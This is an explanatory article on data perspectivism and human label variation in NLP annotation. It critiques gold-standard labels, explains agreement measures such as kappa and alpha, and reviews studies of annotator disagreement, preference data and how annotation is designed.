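# Data perspectivism and human label variation as a critique of gold-standard annotation

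## How gold labels are made and how agreement is measured

Most annotated datasets in natural language processing (NLP) give each text a single label, called the gold label or gold standard, and treat it as correct. Usually several people labelled the text and the makers of the dataset merged their answers. Data perspectivism is the position that the differences lost in merging often carry information, and that researchers should collect and use them. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, distinguish a weak form, which gathers many labels per item but still merges them into one, from a strong form, which keeps them all through training and evaluation.

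Much of the debate concerns tasks such as hate speech detection, where annotators (the people who label the data) often disagree, each with a defensible reason. Such disagreement is called human label variation, a term that excludes mistakes such as misclicks and misread instructions. The same problem arises in training chat assistants, because developers train them on people's judgements of which of two responses is better.

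### From raw text to gold label

A labelling project needs an annotation scheme, which lists the available labels, and guidelines, which explain when to apply each one. For a collection of tweets, the scheme may contain only "offensive" and "not offensive", while the guidelines specify whether swearing among friends counts as offensive. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) describes the recommended procedure. Managers first test the scheme and guidelines in a small pilot. Annotators then label a batch of texts, ideally with at least two people labelling each text, and the managers check how far the annotators agree or have experts inspect a sample. If the result is too poor, the managers retrain the annotators, rewrite the guidelines or send the batch back. They merge the labels only when a batch passes.

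Managers treat disagreement in this procedure as a sign of a problem, and most of their remedies reduce it. A meta-study that Klie and colleagues cite found that agreement rises with more intensive annotator training. The agreement figure in a published dataset therefore depends partly on how much its makers did to raise agreement.

Labels are usually merged, or aggregated, by majority vote, sometimes with an extra annotator to break ties. A slower method is adjudication, in which an expert reads the contested items and decides. The oldest statistical method in common use, which Dawid and Skene proposed in 1979, estimates from the data how often each annotator confuses one label with another and weights the votes accordingly. Like voting and adjudication, it assumes that a true label exists and that annotators report it more or less reliably.

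Practice often falls short of the recommendations. Klie and colleagues reviewed 591 publications that introduced text datasets, up to late 2022, and found 298 in which people had labelled or written the text. Only 22% mentioned a pilot, and 52% reported any measure of agreement. Among the datasets with labels to merge, 34% used majority vote, 14% used an expert's decision, and hardly any used a statistical method. In 46%, the makers did not clearly explain how they had merged the labels. Practice overall may be worse, since the sample leans towards popular datasets from leading conferences, though some authors may have done more than they reported. One of the three researchers did all the labelling for the survey, so it has no agreement figure of its own.

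Developers use gold labels twice. During training, they adjust the model's parameters to make each text's gold label more probable. Then they run the model on texts they had held back and count how often its output matches the gold label. A wrong gold label can therefore distort both training and evaluation, and wrong labels are fairly common. TACRED's creators checked 300 items from the dataset, which is used for identifying relations between people, organisations and other entities, and estimated an error rate of about 6.7%. Other researchers later checked the whole dataset and found a rate of 23.9%.

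All of this assumes that each item has one right answer and that an annotator who departs from it has made an error. Artstein and Poesio write in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that if annotators are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the scheme does not suit the data. They compare such annotators to witnesses who contradict each other about an event. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) call this approach the longstanding paradigm and note a practical reason for it. Crowdworkers, whom researchers hire online and pay by the task, sometimes click at random, and collecting more than one label per item guards against that.

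If each item has one right label, combining labels from several annotators can improve accuracy. Suppose each annotator gives the right label 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote of three annotators is then right 89.6% of the time, and a majority vote of five 94.2%. This calculation assumes that a right answer exists, which perspectivists deny for many tasks, and that annotators don't tend to make the same mistakes.

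### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of inter-annotator agreement is the percentage of items on which two people gave the same label. It is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Artstein and Poesio give an example in which 95% of utterances are statements and 5% are requests for information. Two annotators who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of the items, so an observed agreement of 90% looks excellent but is slightly worse than chance. Chance agreement also depends on the number of labels. Two people who guess evenly among the labels agree half the time when there are two labels and a third of the time when there are three.

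Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the chance agreement, the share of items on which the two annotators would match if each assigned labels at random in their own usual proportions. The numerator is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

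Take two annotators who each mark 20 of 100 tweets as offensive and who agree on 80 of the 100. By chance, both would choose "offensive" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the tweets and "not offensive" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which makes a chance agreement of 0.68. So:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = \frac{0.12}{0.32} = 0.375$$

That is a low value for two people who agree four times out of five, and it is low because most of their agreement is on tweets that neither found offensive. Both annotators marked the same 10 tweets as offensive, each marked another 10 that the other did not, and neither marked the remaining 70. They therefore agreed on only 10 of the 30 tweets that either of them found offensive. If each had marked half the tweets as offensive and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.6.

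Kappa uses one of several estimates of chance agreement. Artstein and Poesio calculate three coefficients for two annotators who agree on 70 of 100 utterances. S, which treats all labels as equally likely, is 0.4. Scott's pi, which assumes that both annotators share one set of label proportions, is 0.341. Kappa, which uses separate proportions for each annotator, is 0.348. The gaps are small here, but a report of "agreement of 0.4" is incomplete without the name of the coefficient.

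Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of annotators, to ordered and numeric scales, and to data with missing labels (Krippendorff, 2011, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*). It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. When two annotators label every item with unordered categories, alpha and kappa are nearly equal, and *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) treats them as equivalent. They differ because alpha's formula includes a small correction for sample size, which brings alpha to 0.378 on the hundred tweets above.

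Nobody has a principled answer to how high these numbers should be. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats the usual rule of thumb for kappa, that values above 0.6 are acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong. The convention for alpha is stricter. It treats data as reliable at 0.8 or above, and allows only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8 and none below 0.667. Klie and colleagues consider all such boundaries arbitrary. They found that most of the alpha values in their survey fell below 0.667. About half of the publications that measured agreement gave the number without interpreting it, and some called values under 0.3 reasonable.

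High agreement shows only that the annotation procedure gives repeatable results, not that the labels are correct. As Artstein and Poesio point out, two witnesses can share a prejudice and both be wrong. Low agreement is even harder to interpret, because it can come from careless annotators, a vague guideline, or a question on which attentive people differ. Kappa could be 0.375 in any of these cases, so someone has to look at the items to find the cause.

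### One tweet in three forms

Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi) is a series of shared tasks, competitions in which research teams build systems for the same data, and its data keep each annotator's own label. Leonardelli, Abercrombie and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, report on the second edition. One of its four datasets, HS-Brexit, holds 1,120 English tweets about immigration and Brexit. Six people labelled every tweet: three Muslim immigrants in the United Kingdom and a control group of three others. One of the tweets describes the arrival of refugees as an invasion by soldiers. With 1 for hate speech and 0 for its absence, the six judgements on that tweet can take three forms:

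| Form | Value for this tweet |
|---|---|
| Unaggregated labels (one per annotator) | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Soft label (share choosing 0, share choosing 1) | [0.67, 0.33] |
| Hard label (majority vote) | 0 |

The hard label does not record the split. A tweet about the weather on which all six annotators voted 0 would get the same hard label, and a model in training would receive the same target for both. In testing, a system that output 1 for the refugee tweet would be marked wrong, although a third of the annotators gave that answer. Although a majority voted 0, only seven of the fifteen possible pairs of annotators agree on this tweet.

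The soft label records the proportion of annotators who chose each label, but not which annotators chose it. A label of [0.67, 0.33] doesn't show whether the two dissenters came from the same group, which matters in HS-Brexit. Leonardelli and colleagues report that whenever the two groups disagreed completely, the Muslim annotators had marked hate and the control group had not. These disagreements were three-to-three ties, so the organisers assigned the hard labels for those tweets at random.

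Merging labels loses no information on many items. All six annotators gave the same label to 69% of the HS-Brexit tweets, and for those the hard label contains everything the soft label does. The share of unanimous items varies a great deal with the material. In MD-Agreement, another of the four datasets, the annotators were unanimous on only 42% of the tweets. Almost 30% split three to two, so the gold label would have reversed if one annotator in the majority had changed their mind. The dataset's makers picked tweets likely to divide people, so these figures should not be taken as typical of ordinary data.

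### Preference pairs and reward models

For chat assistants the thing to label is usually a preference pair: two responses to one prompt, which annotators compare. From many such comparisons developers train a reward model, which gives any single response a score, and they then train the assistant to produce responses that score highly. The usual link between comparisons and scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of responses A and B, the probability that an annotator prefers A is the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference between them:

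$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the probability to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the formula. If six annotators compare a pair and four prefer A, a developer can merge their votes as the makers of a tweet dataset would, and the pair enters training as a win for A. A developer who keeps all six votes still ends up with one score per response, and can't tell from the gap between two scores whether everyone finds A slightly better or a minority firmly prefers B.

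## The perspectivist argument against a single correct label

A developer who reduces a four-to-two split among annotators to one gold label treats the two dissenters as mistaken, or at least as safe to ignore. Some perspectivists object that the item has no single right answer. Others accept that it may have one, but object that a majority vote is a poor way to find it or that the same people are repeatedly outvoted.

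### From seven myths to an end in itself

Aroyo and Welty (2015) made an early attack on the gold standard in *Truth Is a Lie*, which drew on work with medical texts. They asked annotators what relation a sentence expressed between two highlighted terms, such as whether a drug treats a disease or causes it. They concluded that people who build datasets believe seven myths: that every example has one correct interpretation, that disagreement is bad, that detailed guidelines help, that one annotator per example is enough, that experts annotate better than lay people, that all examples are equally good, and that labels stay valid forever.

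Aroyo and Welty use two example sentences to show why they think disagreement is useful. One calls antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, and every annotator chose "treats". The other says that antibiotics were scarce in the Second World War, so DDT had to be used against the insects that carry typhus. Annotators disagreed about this sentence because a reader has to infer that antibiotics treat the disease. Aroyo and Welty treat this disagreement as a measure of how clearly a sentence expresses a relation, and they give unclear sentences less weight in training and testing. They argue that guidelines that force an answer would destroy that measure while "perfuming the agreement scores". They also claim, much more broadly, that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative and has most to do with agreement and consensus.

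According to Cabitza and colleagues, Valerio Basile extended the argument to evaluation in the 2020 conference paper *It's the End of the Gold Standard as We Know It*, holding that researchers should account for disagreement when they score a system. Training a model on everyone's labels and then scoring it against the majority penalises it for learning the minority's answer. Basile also grouped the annotators of hate speech datasets by how similarly they had labelled, and the groups gave clues to social backgrounds that crowdsourcing normally hides. Basile and several co-authors repeated the demand in 2021 in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*. According to Fleisig and colleagues, the paper lists causes of disagreement other than subjectivity, including task difficulty and annotator skill.

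The Perspectivist Data Manifesto, a joint statement by researchers in the field, asks dataset makers to create and distribute data with unaggregated labels. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) made the same request in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*. They also asked makers to describe how they recruited and selected annotators and, where they can do so responsibly, to publish the annotators' social backgrounds, which are needed to check whether one social group is consistently outvoted.

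The term "human label variation" comes from Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*. Plank defines it as plausible variation in annotation, and avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the views cannot all hold. Plank accepts a single label for questions such as whether "learn" is a verb, but wants the rest of the field to change its data, training methods and scoring together. Scoring had changed least, as most papers that proposed ways to learn from labels that vary between annotators still tested their models against gold labels.

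Cabitza and colleagues introduced the distinction between weak and strong perspectivism in 2023. The weak form is broad enough to include a meeting in which several experts discuss a case and settle on one position, provided that everyone could speak. Someone who firmly believes in one right answer can therefore be a weak perspectivist, collecting many labels only because single annotators are unreliable. The strong form requires more, although the easiest way to adopt it is crude. A developer copies each item into the training set once for every label it received. Cabitza and colleagues also list drawbacks. Many annotators are expensive, most learning methods are designed for one label per item, and it is harder to establish whether a model works without a gold standard.

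Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) go furthest in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*. They argue that researchers first saw variation as noise, then as a signal that could improve models, and should now treat it as a *Selbstzweck*, an end in itself, because it embodies the plurality of human values. They are thinking mainly of preference data for assistants. If variation is valuable in itself, an experiment in which unaggregated labels fail to improve a model is no reason to discard them. The argument for keeping them then has to be ethical, and Xu and colleagues concede that keeping them will require money and computing power.

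The position now has many advocates but has not displaced the old practice. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed research from 2020 to 2025 at seven leading venues and describe the field as still caught in a "consensus trap".

### Four claims and the evidence each needs

Perspectivist papers often run together four claims that need different evidence and call for different remedies.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Remedy if it is true |
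|---|---|---|
| Some items have several right answers | Careful annotators stay divided when researchers add labels and context, and each side has a defensible reason | Keep the differing labels |
| Majority labels misrepresent the annotators | Many annotators depart from the majority more often than slips would explain | Publish the spread of labels, or recruit more annotators |
| Merging silences minorities | One social group loses votes more often than others, or always in the same direction | Change who annotates or how votes count |
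| Keeping disagreement makes better models | Models trained on unaggregated labels beat models trained on gold labels in a fair test | Train on unaggregated labels |

Any of these claims can hold without the others. Suppose only two of ten annotators know that a certain phrase is a coded insult. The item has one right answer, but merging the labels still overrides the two people who know it. If annotators instead split at random over whether a joke is funny, neither answer is wrong, and no group is outvoted more often than another.

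The claim about better models has to be tested by experiment. Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2020) reported early support for it in *Modeling Annotator Perspective and Polarized Opinions to Improve Hate Speech Detection*, where models trained on separate groups' labels outperformed a model trained on fully merged ones. The section on training methods covers this question more fully. The other three claims concern the labels themselves.

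### Do careful readers stay divided?

Natural language inference is a good test because it looks objective. Annotators read two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

For *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and showed each pair to 50 crowdworkers. The workers rated the hypothesis on a slider from −50 (definitely false) to 50 (definitely true). Pavlick and Kwiatkowski then dropped 14 workers whose ratings hardly correlated with other people's and 37 who gave too few usable ratings. That left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

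They reasoned that if a pair has one true value and people report it imprecisely, the ratings should form a single bell curve around that value, while two camps of readers would produce two peaks. For each pair, they fitted both a single curve and a mixture of several curves, then checked which better predicted ten held-back ratings. Most pairs had one peak, as the gold standard assumes, but in 20% of them a second curve carried more than a fifth of the weight, and the extra curves usually helped to predict the held-back ratings. The disagreement over one divided pair depended on whether swatting something has to be forceful, and over another on whether "confess that" guarantees the truth of what follows.

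Plank cites this result as plausible variation in at least 20% of the data, which is slightly more than the method can show. The method shows that the split between workers is reproducible, so another sample would probably divide in the same way. But a second peak would also appear if one worker in five misread the instructions in the same way, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski deliberately gave little instruction. Their examples are stronger evidence than the percentage because a reader can see that both answers are reasonable.

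Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, took greater precautions against careless work. For their dataset, ChaosNLI, they collected 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items. Workers had to pass a test on five easy items and then a training round. After that, about one item in ten was a hidden check with a known answer, and the researchers blocked anyone who scored below 75% on the checks. They also warned workers that an automatic detector would estimate their accuracy. If anything, this warning pushed workers towards the answer they expected others to give, but they still disagreed on many items.

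Two of their items each received three votes for entailment and two for neutral from the original five annotators. In one, a person glides with a huge parachute as the sun rises, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety with the parachute. The hundred new annotators split 50 to 50. In the other, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. This time, 93 of the new annotators chose neutral and 7 chose entailment. Workers averaged about 92% on the easy check items, so slips alone could account for those seven votes but not for the split over the parachute. The original five annotators' votes were therefore divided the same way on an item that splits people evenly and on one where almost everyone agrees, and in the second case they also produced the wrong gold label.

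The new majority label differed from the old one on 25.0% of the items from SNLI and 31.8% of those from MNLI, two widely used inference datasets. Nie and colleagues had picked these items because only three of the five original annotators supported the gold label. The changed labels make up 3.8% and 5.1% of the full sets of about 10,000 items from which they picked. They did not select items for disagreement from a third source, which had one original label per item, and there the label changed on 10.6% of items.

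Those changes are stronger evidence against small panels than against gold labels. If 60% of people favour one label out of two, the majority among five randomly chosen annotators will favour the other label 32% of the time. A project could correct this by hiring more annotators and still merge their votes into one label. Only the items that stay divided at a hundred labels are evidence against a single correct answer. These items also matter for Basile's point about evaluation, because the language models that Nie and colleagues tested were almost perfect where people agreed and barely better than guessing where they did not. A researcher who tries to remove the remaining errors may be teaching a model how five people happened to vote.

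Annotators disagreed more when Pavlick and Kwiatkowski gave them more context, which counts against the objection that they disagree only because sentences out of context are underspecified. The experiment used 300 pairs of related words, such as opposites. Raters saw the words alone, then the words in sentences, and then one of the sentences inside its full paragraph. The variance of the rescaled ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. The researchers call the experiment exploratory, and longer texts also tire people, which could explain some of the increase. However, tiredness should scatter the ratings, not sort them into two camps. By the researchers' measure of separate camps, words divided people least, and sentences and paragraphs divided them about equally.

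Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, ran a sharper version of this test. SNLI's premises began as photo captions, so the researchers could replace a caption with the photo itself. They chose 225 items originally labeled neutral. The same five people judged each item twice, first with the caption and later with the photo, and each time gave a label, a confidence score from 1 to 6 and an explanation. Average disagreement, measured as entropy (zero when everyone agrees), did not clearly change. It was 0.47 with captions and 0.54 with photos, and the confidence interval for the difference just includes zero. But many individual items did change, with disagreement falling on 63 and rising on 85. On another 27, all five annotators agreed both times but chose a different label after seeing the photo. A photo can settle a question that the caption left open, but it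 can also contain details that people disagree about.

Annotators on both sides of a split were fairly confident. Their confidence averaged 4.7 on captions that divided them three to two, against 5.4 on unanimous ones. This suggests that the dissenters were not guessing, though people can be confident and wrong. The sample also limits the conclusions. The researchers chose neutral items because a photo was especially likely to change their labels, and five labels per item is few. Three of the 21 annotators were co-authors, although excluding them did not change the main results.

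### How well a majority label represents the annotators

Cabitza and colleagues cite a radiology study to show that the problem reaches beyond language. Thirteen radiologists diagnosed 427 images. Agreement was fairly good, with an average alpha of 0.76, but no radiologist matched the majority on more than 89% of the cases. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that the majority diagnosis represented all the radiologists poorly, or only a few of them well.

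The numbers are equally consistent with the opposite conclusion, that the majority label is the best one available even though every radiologist departs from it fairly often. Suppose the diagnosis is a yes or a no, and each of 13 radiologists independently gets it right 85% of the time. Each will then match the majority on roughly 85% of the images, and the majority will be right on more than 99.8% of them. Agreement rates can't show whether the dissenting diagnoses were defensible, so preferring the perspectivist reading would require other evidence, perhaps from a biopsy or the patients' later history.

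The argument is stronger for tasks where no external test, such as a biopsy, can settle the correct label. Prabhakaran and colleagues took three datasets that had kept individual labels, covering hate speech, sentiment and six emotions, and calculated Cohen's kappa between each annotator's labels and the majority's. For joy, most annotators agreed with the majority at about the same rate. For disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3. In the sentiment data, more than 450 of 1,481 annotators had very low agreement with the majority labels meant to summarize their views.

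Measurement explains some of this gap. Kappa drops when a label is rare, as it did for the hundred tweets earlier, and presumably most online comments express no disgust. The sentiment annotators labelled only 40 texts each on average, so any one person's kappa is imprecise. Prabhakaran and colleagues also acknowledge that some low scorers may have been careless or misunderstood the task. Even so, they show that the share of annotators a majority label represents can vary greatly between tasks, and nobody can detect this from a dataset that contains only the merged labels.

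### Who loses the vote

If the annotators outvoted on each item were a random selection, merging labels would treat everyone alike over a whole dataset. Prabhakaran and colleagues checked this in the sentiment data, where the annotators had stated their race, gender and politics. White annotators agreed with the majority label more (average kappa 0.42) than Black annotators did (0.37), and the difference was statistically significant. The differences between men and women, and between conservatives, moderates and liberals, were not statistically significant.

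This result is modest evidence. The gap of 0.05 is about a fifth of the standard deviation within each group, so two white annotators typically differed from each other by far more than that. The researchers ran one test for each of three characteristics, and after the usual correction for multiple tests, the result for race (p = 0.02) would narrowly miss the conventional threshold for significance. Fleisig and colleagues later cite it as evidence that merged labels agree disproportionately with white annotators, but they leave out the size of the gap.

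*Whose Opinions Matter?* (Akhtar, Basile and Patti, 2021) introduced HS-Brexit, a dataset of tweets about immigration that shows a clearer pattern from far fewer people. Three of the annotators were Muslim immigrants, and the control group were doctoral students with Western backgrounds. Whenever the two groups split completely, the immigrants labelled the tweet as hate speech and the control group did not. If these splits were accidents, some of them should have gone the other way. Leonardelli and colleagues note that many of the tweets carried hashtags such as #illegals and #rapists, which the immigrants may have been reacting to.

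The gold label here depends on who is on the panel. These tweets tied only because each group had three members. A six-person panel drawn from the British public would rarely include three Muslim immigrants, so the control group's answer would usually have won. The data cannot show that Muslim immigrants in general would agree with these three, which would require repeating the exercise with a much larger group.

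Demographic groups do not always explain why annotators disagree, and Fleisig and colleagues criticise perspectivist work for often assuming that they do. They cite one study of hate speech in which gender, age, education and sexual orientation, taken one at a time, did not predict disagreement well, and another that found no significant gender differences across several tasks. In their own earlier research on hate speech, race, social media use and whether people thought toxic content online was a problem all helped to predict their labels. A project that balances its annotators by age and gender may therefore miss the divisions that most affect its labels. Crowdsourcing also skews the sample, since American workers on Mechanical Turk, a large platform for paid online tasks, are younger and more often white than the US population as a whole.

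### From "people disagree" to "each is right"

None of this evidence establishes that both sides are right when annotators disagree, and in some fields they clearly can't both be. Cabitza and colleagues mention a study of the identification of Parkinson's disease in which assessors disagreed in more than half of the cases, and group deliberation did not remove the disagreement entirely. Each patient either had the disease or did not, so the disagreement shows that the evidence in those cases was hard to read. A doctor might well want to know about the disagreement as a measure of uncertainty about whether a patient has the disease, and a defender of gold labels can accept that.

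When both sides of a disagreement seem right, they have often answered different questions. Aroyo and Welty describe a sentence about a physician who identified "the relationship between" haemophilia and a joint disease that accompanies it. Medical experts marked the relation as "causes" because they knew that haemophilia causes the disease. Lay annotators marked no relation because the sentence doesn't state one. Both groups were right about the question they answered, and a clearer question would have had one answer. The same can happen with very simple tasks. Plank offers "Does this image contain a bird?" as a question on which people agree, but Fleisig and colleagues cite research in which annotators disagreed about whether a picture of a bird counts as one.

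Clearer questions do not resolve every disagreement. Competent English speakers differ over whether swatting has to be forceful, and it is hard to see what fact could prove either side wrong, since a word's meaning depends on how speakers use it. A researcher could choose one answer for the dataset, but that choice would not show what the word means in English. Items like this are the best evidence that some questions have more than one right answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's results suggest that such items are a minority in natural language inference, but too large a minority to ignore.

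If annotators report whether a tweet offends them, each sincere answer is correct, because it describes that annotator's own reaction. But a platform has to decide whether to remove the tweet, and these reports don't settle that. Two moderators can reasonably disagree about removal, but the platform can act on only one of their answers. For such cases, Xu and colleagues propose following the courts, which issue one binding ruling by majority and publish the dissents with it.

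Perspectivists also make an argument from experience that is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone is right. Fleisig and colleagues object to the habit of calling dissenters biased. An annotator from an affected community may differ from the average because they know more about the context, in which case the average reflects prejudice. In HS-Brexit, this would mean that the immigrants recognised hostility the control group missed. If so, the control group made a mistake, and the tweets have a right answer that a better-informed panel would have found. That is a good reason to choose annotators differently or weight their votes, but not to keep the control group's labels as an equally valid perspective.

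Aroyo and Welty's relativism does not help here, and they do not apply it consistently. They score each crowdworker by agreement with the others and label as low quality anyone who regularly disagrees with the crowd and with every other individual. This sensibly filters out people who click at random, but it would also discard the one annotator who recognised a coded insult. A theory that ties truth to consensus cannot explain what went wrong in such a case. Their example of changing truth has a similar weakness. They suggest that annotators would have labelled Osama bin Laden a hero in the 1990s and a terrorist after 2001, and that both labels are valid for their time. But al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in 1998, whatever label annotators would have chosen that year. The change in 2001 was mainly that more people knew about him.

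Everyone in this debate therefore needs a limit on which answers count. Plank limits them to "plausible" ones and calls for theoretical work on how an error differs from a hard case. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of a painting of a bird, which an annotator may reasonably label "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". They complain that researchers usually leave the limit unstated for contested concepts such as toxicity. The annotators who happen to take part then set it by default, and people who think it unfair have nothing definite to challenge. Treating variation as an end in itself does not avoid the problem, because somebody still has to decide whether the labels of an annotator who approves of racial abuse are worth preserving.

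Fleisig and colleagues want researchers to make that choice openly, on a range from democratic to expert-driven. A medical task needs annotators with medical training, while a community that sets its own rules should hear from all its members. They also warn that how a researcher describes the task can change the labels. In an experiment they cite, annotators judged the same items by answering either a factual question, such as whether an outfit has a certain feature, or a question about rules, such as whether the outfit breaks a dress code that bans that feature. Annotators were less likely to report a violation than to report the feature that constituted it. Some apparent differences between annotators may therefore depend on what they were told their answers were for.

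## Designing the annotation: one shared rule or many opinions

Before anyone labels a text, the project's managers have to decide whether a label will record if the text breaks a written rule or what each annotator thinks of it. For the tweet that describes the arrival of refugees as an invasion, they could ask annotators "Does this break our hate speech policy?" or "Do you find this hateful?" A four-to-two split on the policy question suggests that someone misread the policy or that the policy has a gap, but the same split on the personal question may just be an accurate record of six opinions.

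*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls these approaches prescriptive and descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, annotators must apply one stated standard and set their own views aside, while in descriptive annotation they label according to those views. Similarly, a prescriptive grammar sets rules for how people should speak, and a descriptive grammar records how they do speak. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) classes perspectivist annotation as descriptive.

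### What each approach is good for

Röttger and colleagues do not rank the two approaches, because each suits different uses. A social media company that removes posts under a content policy needs a model that applies that policy, so its annotators should apply it too, whatever they think of it. Disagreement among them then signals mistakes or faulty guidelines, as in the traditional procedure. A written rule also gives outsiders something definite to object to. But the rule is hard to write, because someone has to choose whose belief it will express, and even long legal definitions of hate speech leave gaps that annotators fill with their own judgement.

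Descriptive annotation works like a very detailed survey that can show which texts people disagree about and which groups differ. In one study that Röttger and colleagues cite, views on the harm of sexually explicit language varied widely across eight countries, while people in all eight considered support for mass murder very harmful. But a survey of opinions has no correct answers to check against, so it is hard to tell an unusual opinion from a mistake, a problem discussed in the next section. Agreement coefficients also measure, at best, how subjective the task is rather than the quality of the data.

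To show the contrast, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 UK crowdworkers to three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The descriptive group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful and was told to disregard what others might think. The prescriptive group judged whether the post met the criteria for hate speech and had a link to detailed guidelines. A control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but had only a short definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, or people for belonging to one. Fleiss' kappa in the table is a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

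| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

In the descriptive and control groups, chance agreement works out at about two thirds, which is why agreement above 70% gives such low kappas. Detailed guidelines made a very large difference to agreement, but asking for an objective judgement made none. The control group disagreed over much the same posts as the descriptive group, which suggests that its members relied on their own opinions.

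Röttger and colleagues used only tweets on which three earlier annotators had split two to one, so the low kappas exaggerate how much people disagree about ordinary tweets. The kappa of 0.78 is more impressive for the same reason. It shows that twenty annotators can learn to apply one standard to difficult cases, though not that the standard is a good one.

The control group also shows what happens when a project does not choose between the two approaches. Its members received a prescriptive question but gave descriptive answers. A model trained on their majority labels would not enforce any written policy, because each annotator filled the gaps in the definition differently. The labels would also be a poor survey of opinion, since the annotators had instructions to suppress their own views. Röttger and colleagues call this an undesirable middle ground. They classified 11 English datasets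 on hate speech and other abuse and found that five clearly followed one of the two approaches, four leaned towards one, and two fitted neither. One of those last two supplied the tweets for their experiment. Its makers had given annotators a brief definition that depended partly on what the tweet's author seemed to intend.

Descriptive projects still need guidelines, because annotators who understand the question differently are answering different questions. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Berlin decided". Annotators may label Berlin as a location or as an organisation, and without a rule for cities that stand for governments, their labels will differ only because the guidelines don't cover the case. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) asked annotators to find enthymemes,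 arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion, in tweets about COVID-19 and immigration. Their guidelines standardised the task by specifying which topics counted and requiring annotators to write out the argument they saw, but allowed different reconstructions of the same argument.

### What better instructions can do

Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, measured how much revised instructions raised agreement among annotators. Their benchmark tests how well models judge responses to prompts that combine text and images. For part of it, three paid experts judged whether each of two responses was correct and which was better. In pilot rounds, some experts flagged questions that nobody could settle, such as whether a liquid pictured on a garage floor was water or oil. Yasunaga and colleagues then told the annotators to consider only major errors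 and omissions, and explained that these were serious misreadings of the image, flawed reasoning and false facts. The share of correctness judgements that were unanimous rose from 0.61 to 0.75, and the share of comparisons without disagreement from 0.63 to 0.75.

Some of this gain came from changing the question. The liquid on the floor was still ambiguous, but annotators no longer had to judge it. This is a good way to improve a prescriptive task, as long as users of the benchmark know that "correct" means "free of major errors". Practice may also have helped, and there was no control group using the old instructions to rule this out.

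The remaining quarter is harder to explain. Suppose every response is plainly correct or incorrect, and each of the three experts independently makes a mistake 9% of the time. They will then agree unanimously on 75% of the responses, so mistakes alone could explain all the remaining disagreement. That error rate is plausible, since the screened crowdworkers in ChaosNLI missed about 8% of even their easy check items. But the experts would reach the same figure without making any mistakes if a quarter of the responses had flaws that one competent person would call major and another minor.

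Differences of taste probably matter more for the comparisons. Two accurate captions of the same photograph can differ in length and liveliness, and an instruction to look for major errors does not help annotators choose between them. Yasunaga and colleagues dropped a comparison if all three experts gave different verdicts or most called the responses about equal, so their benchmark does not test models on those cases. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point to another possible source of disagreement, which is that a single annotator may consider several ratings correct. Two people who would accept the same pair of answers can then appear to disagree because the form made each pick one. A project could check for this by letting annotators mark every answer they would accept.

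Detailed instructions do not always produce high agreement. For *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), annotators had half an hour of training, then scored responses from 1 to 5 using a rubric and a model answer. Two annotators gave the same score only 52.2% of the time, and in 17.1% of cases their scores were at least three points apart.

### Whom to ask, and how many

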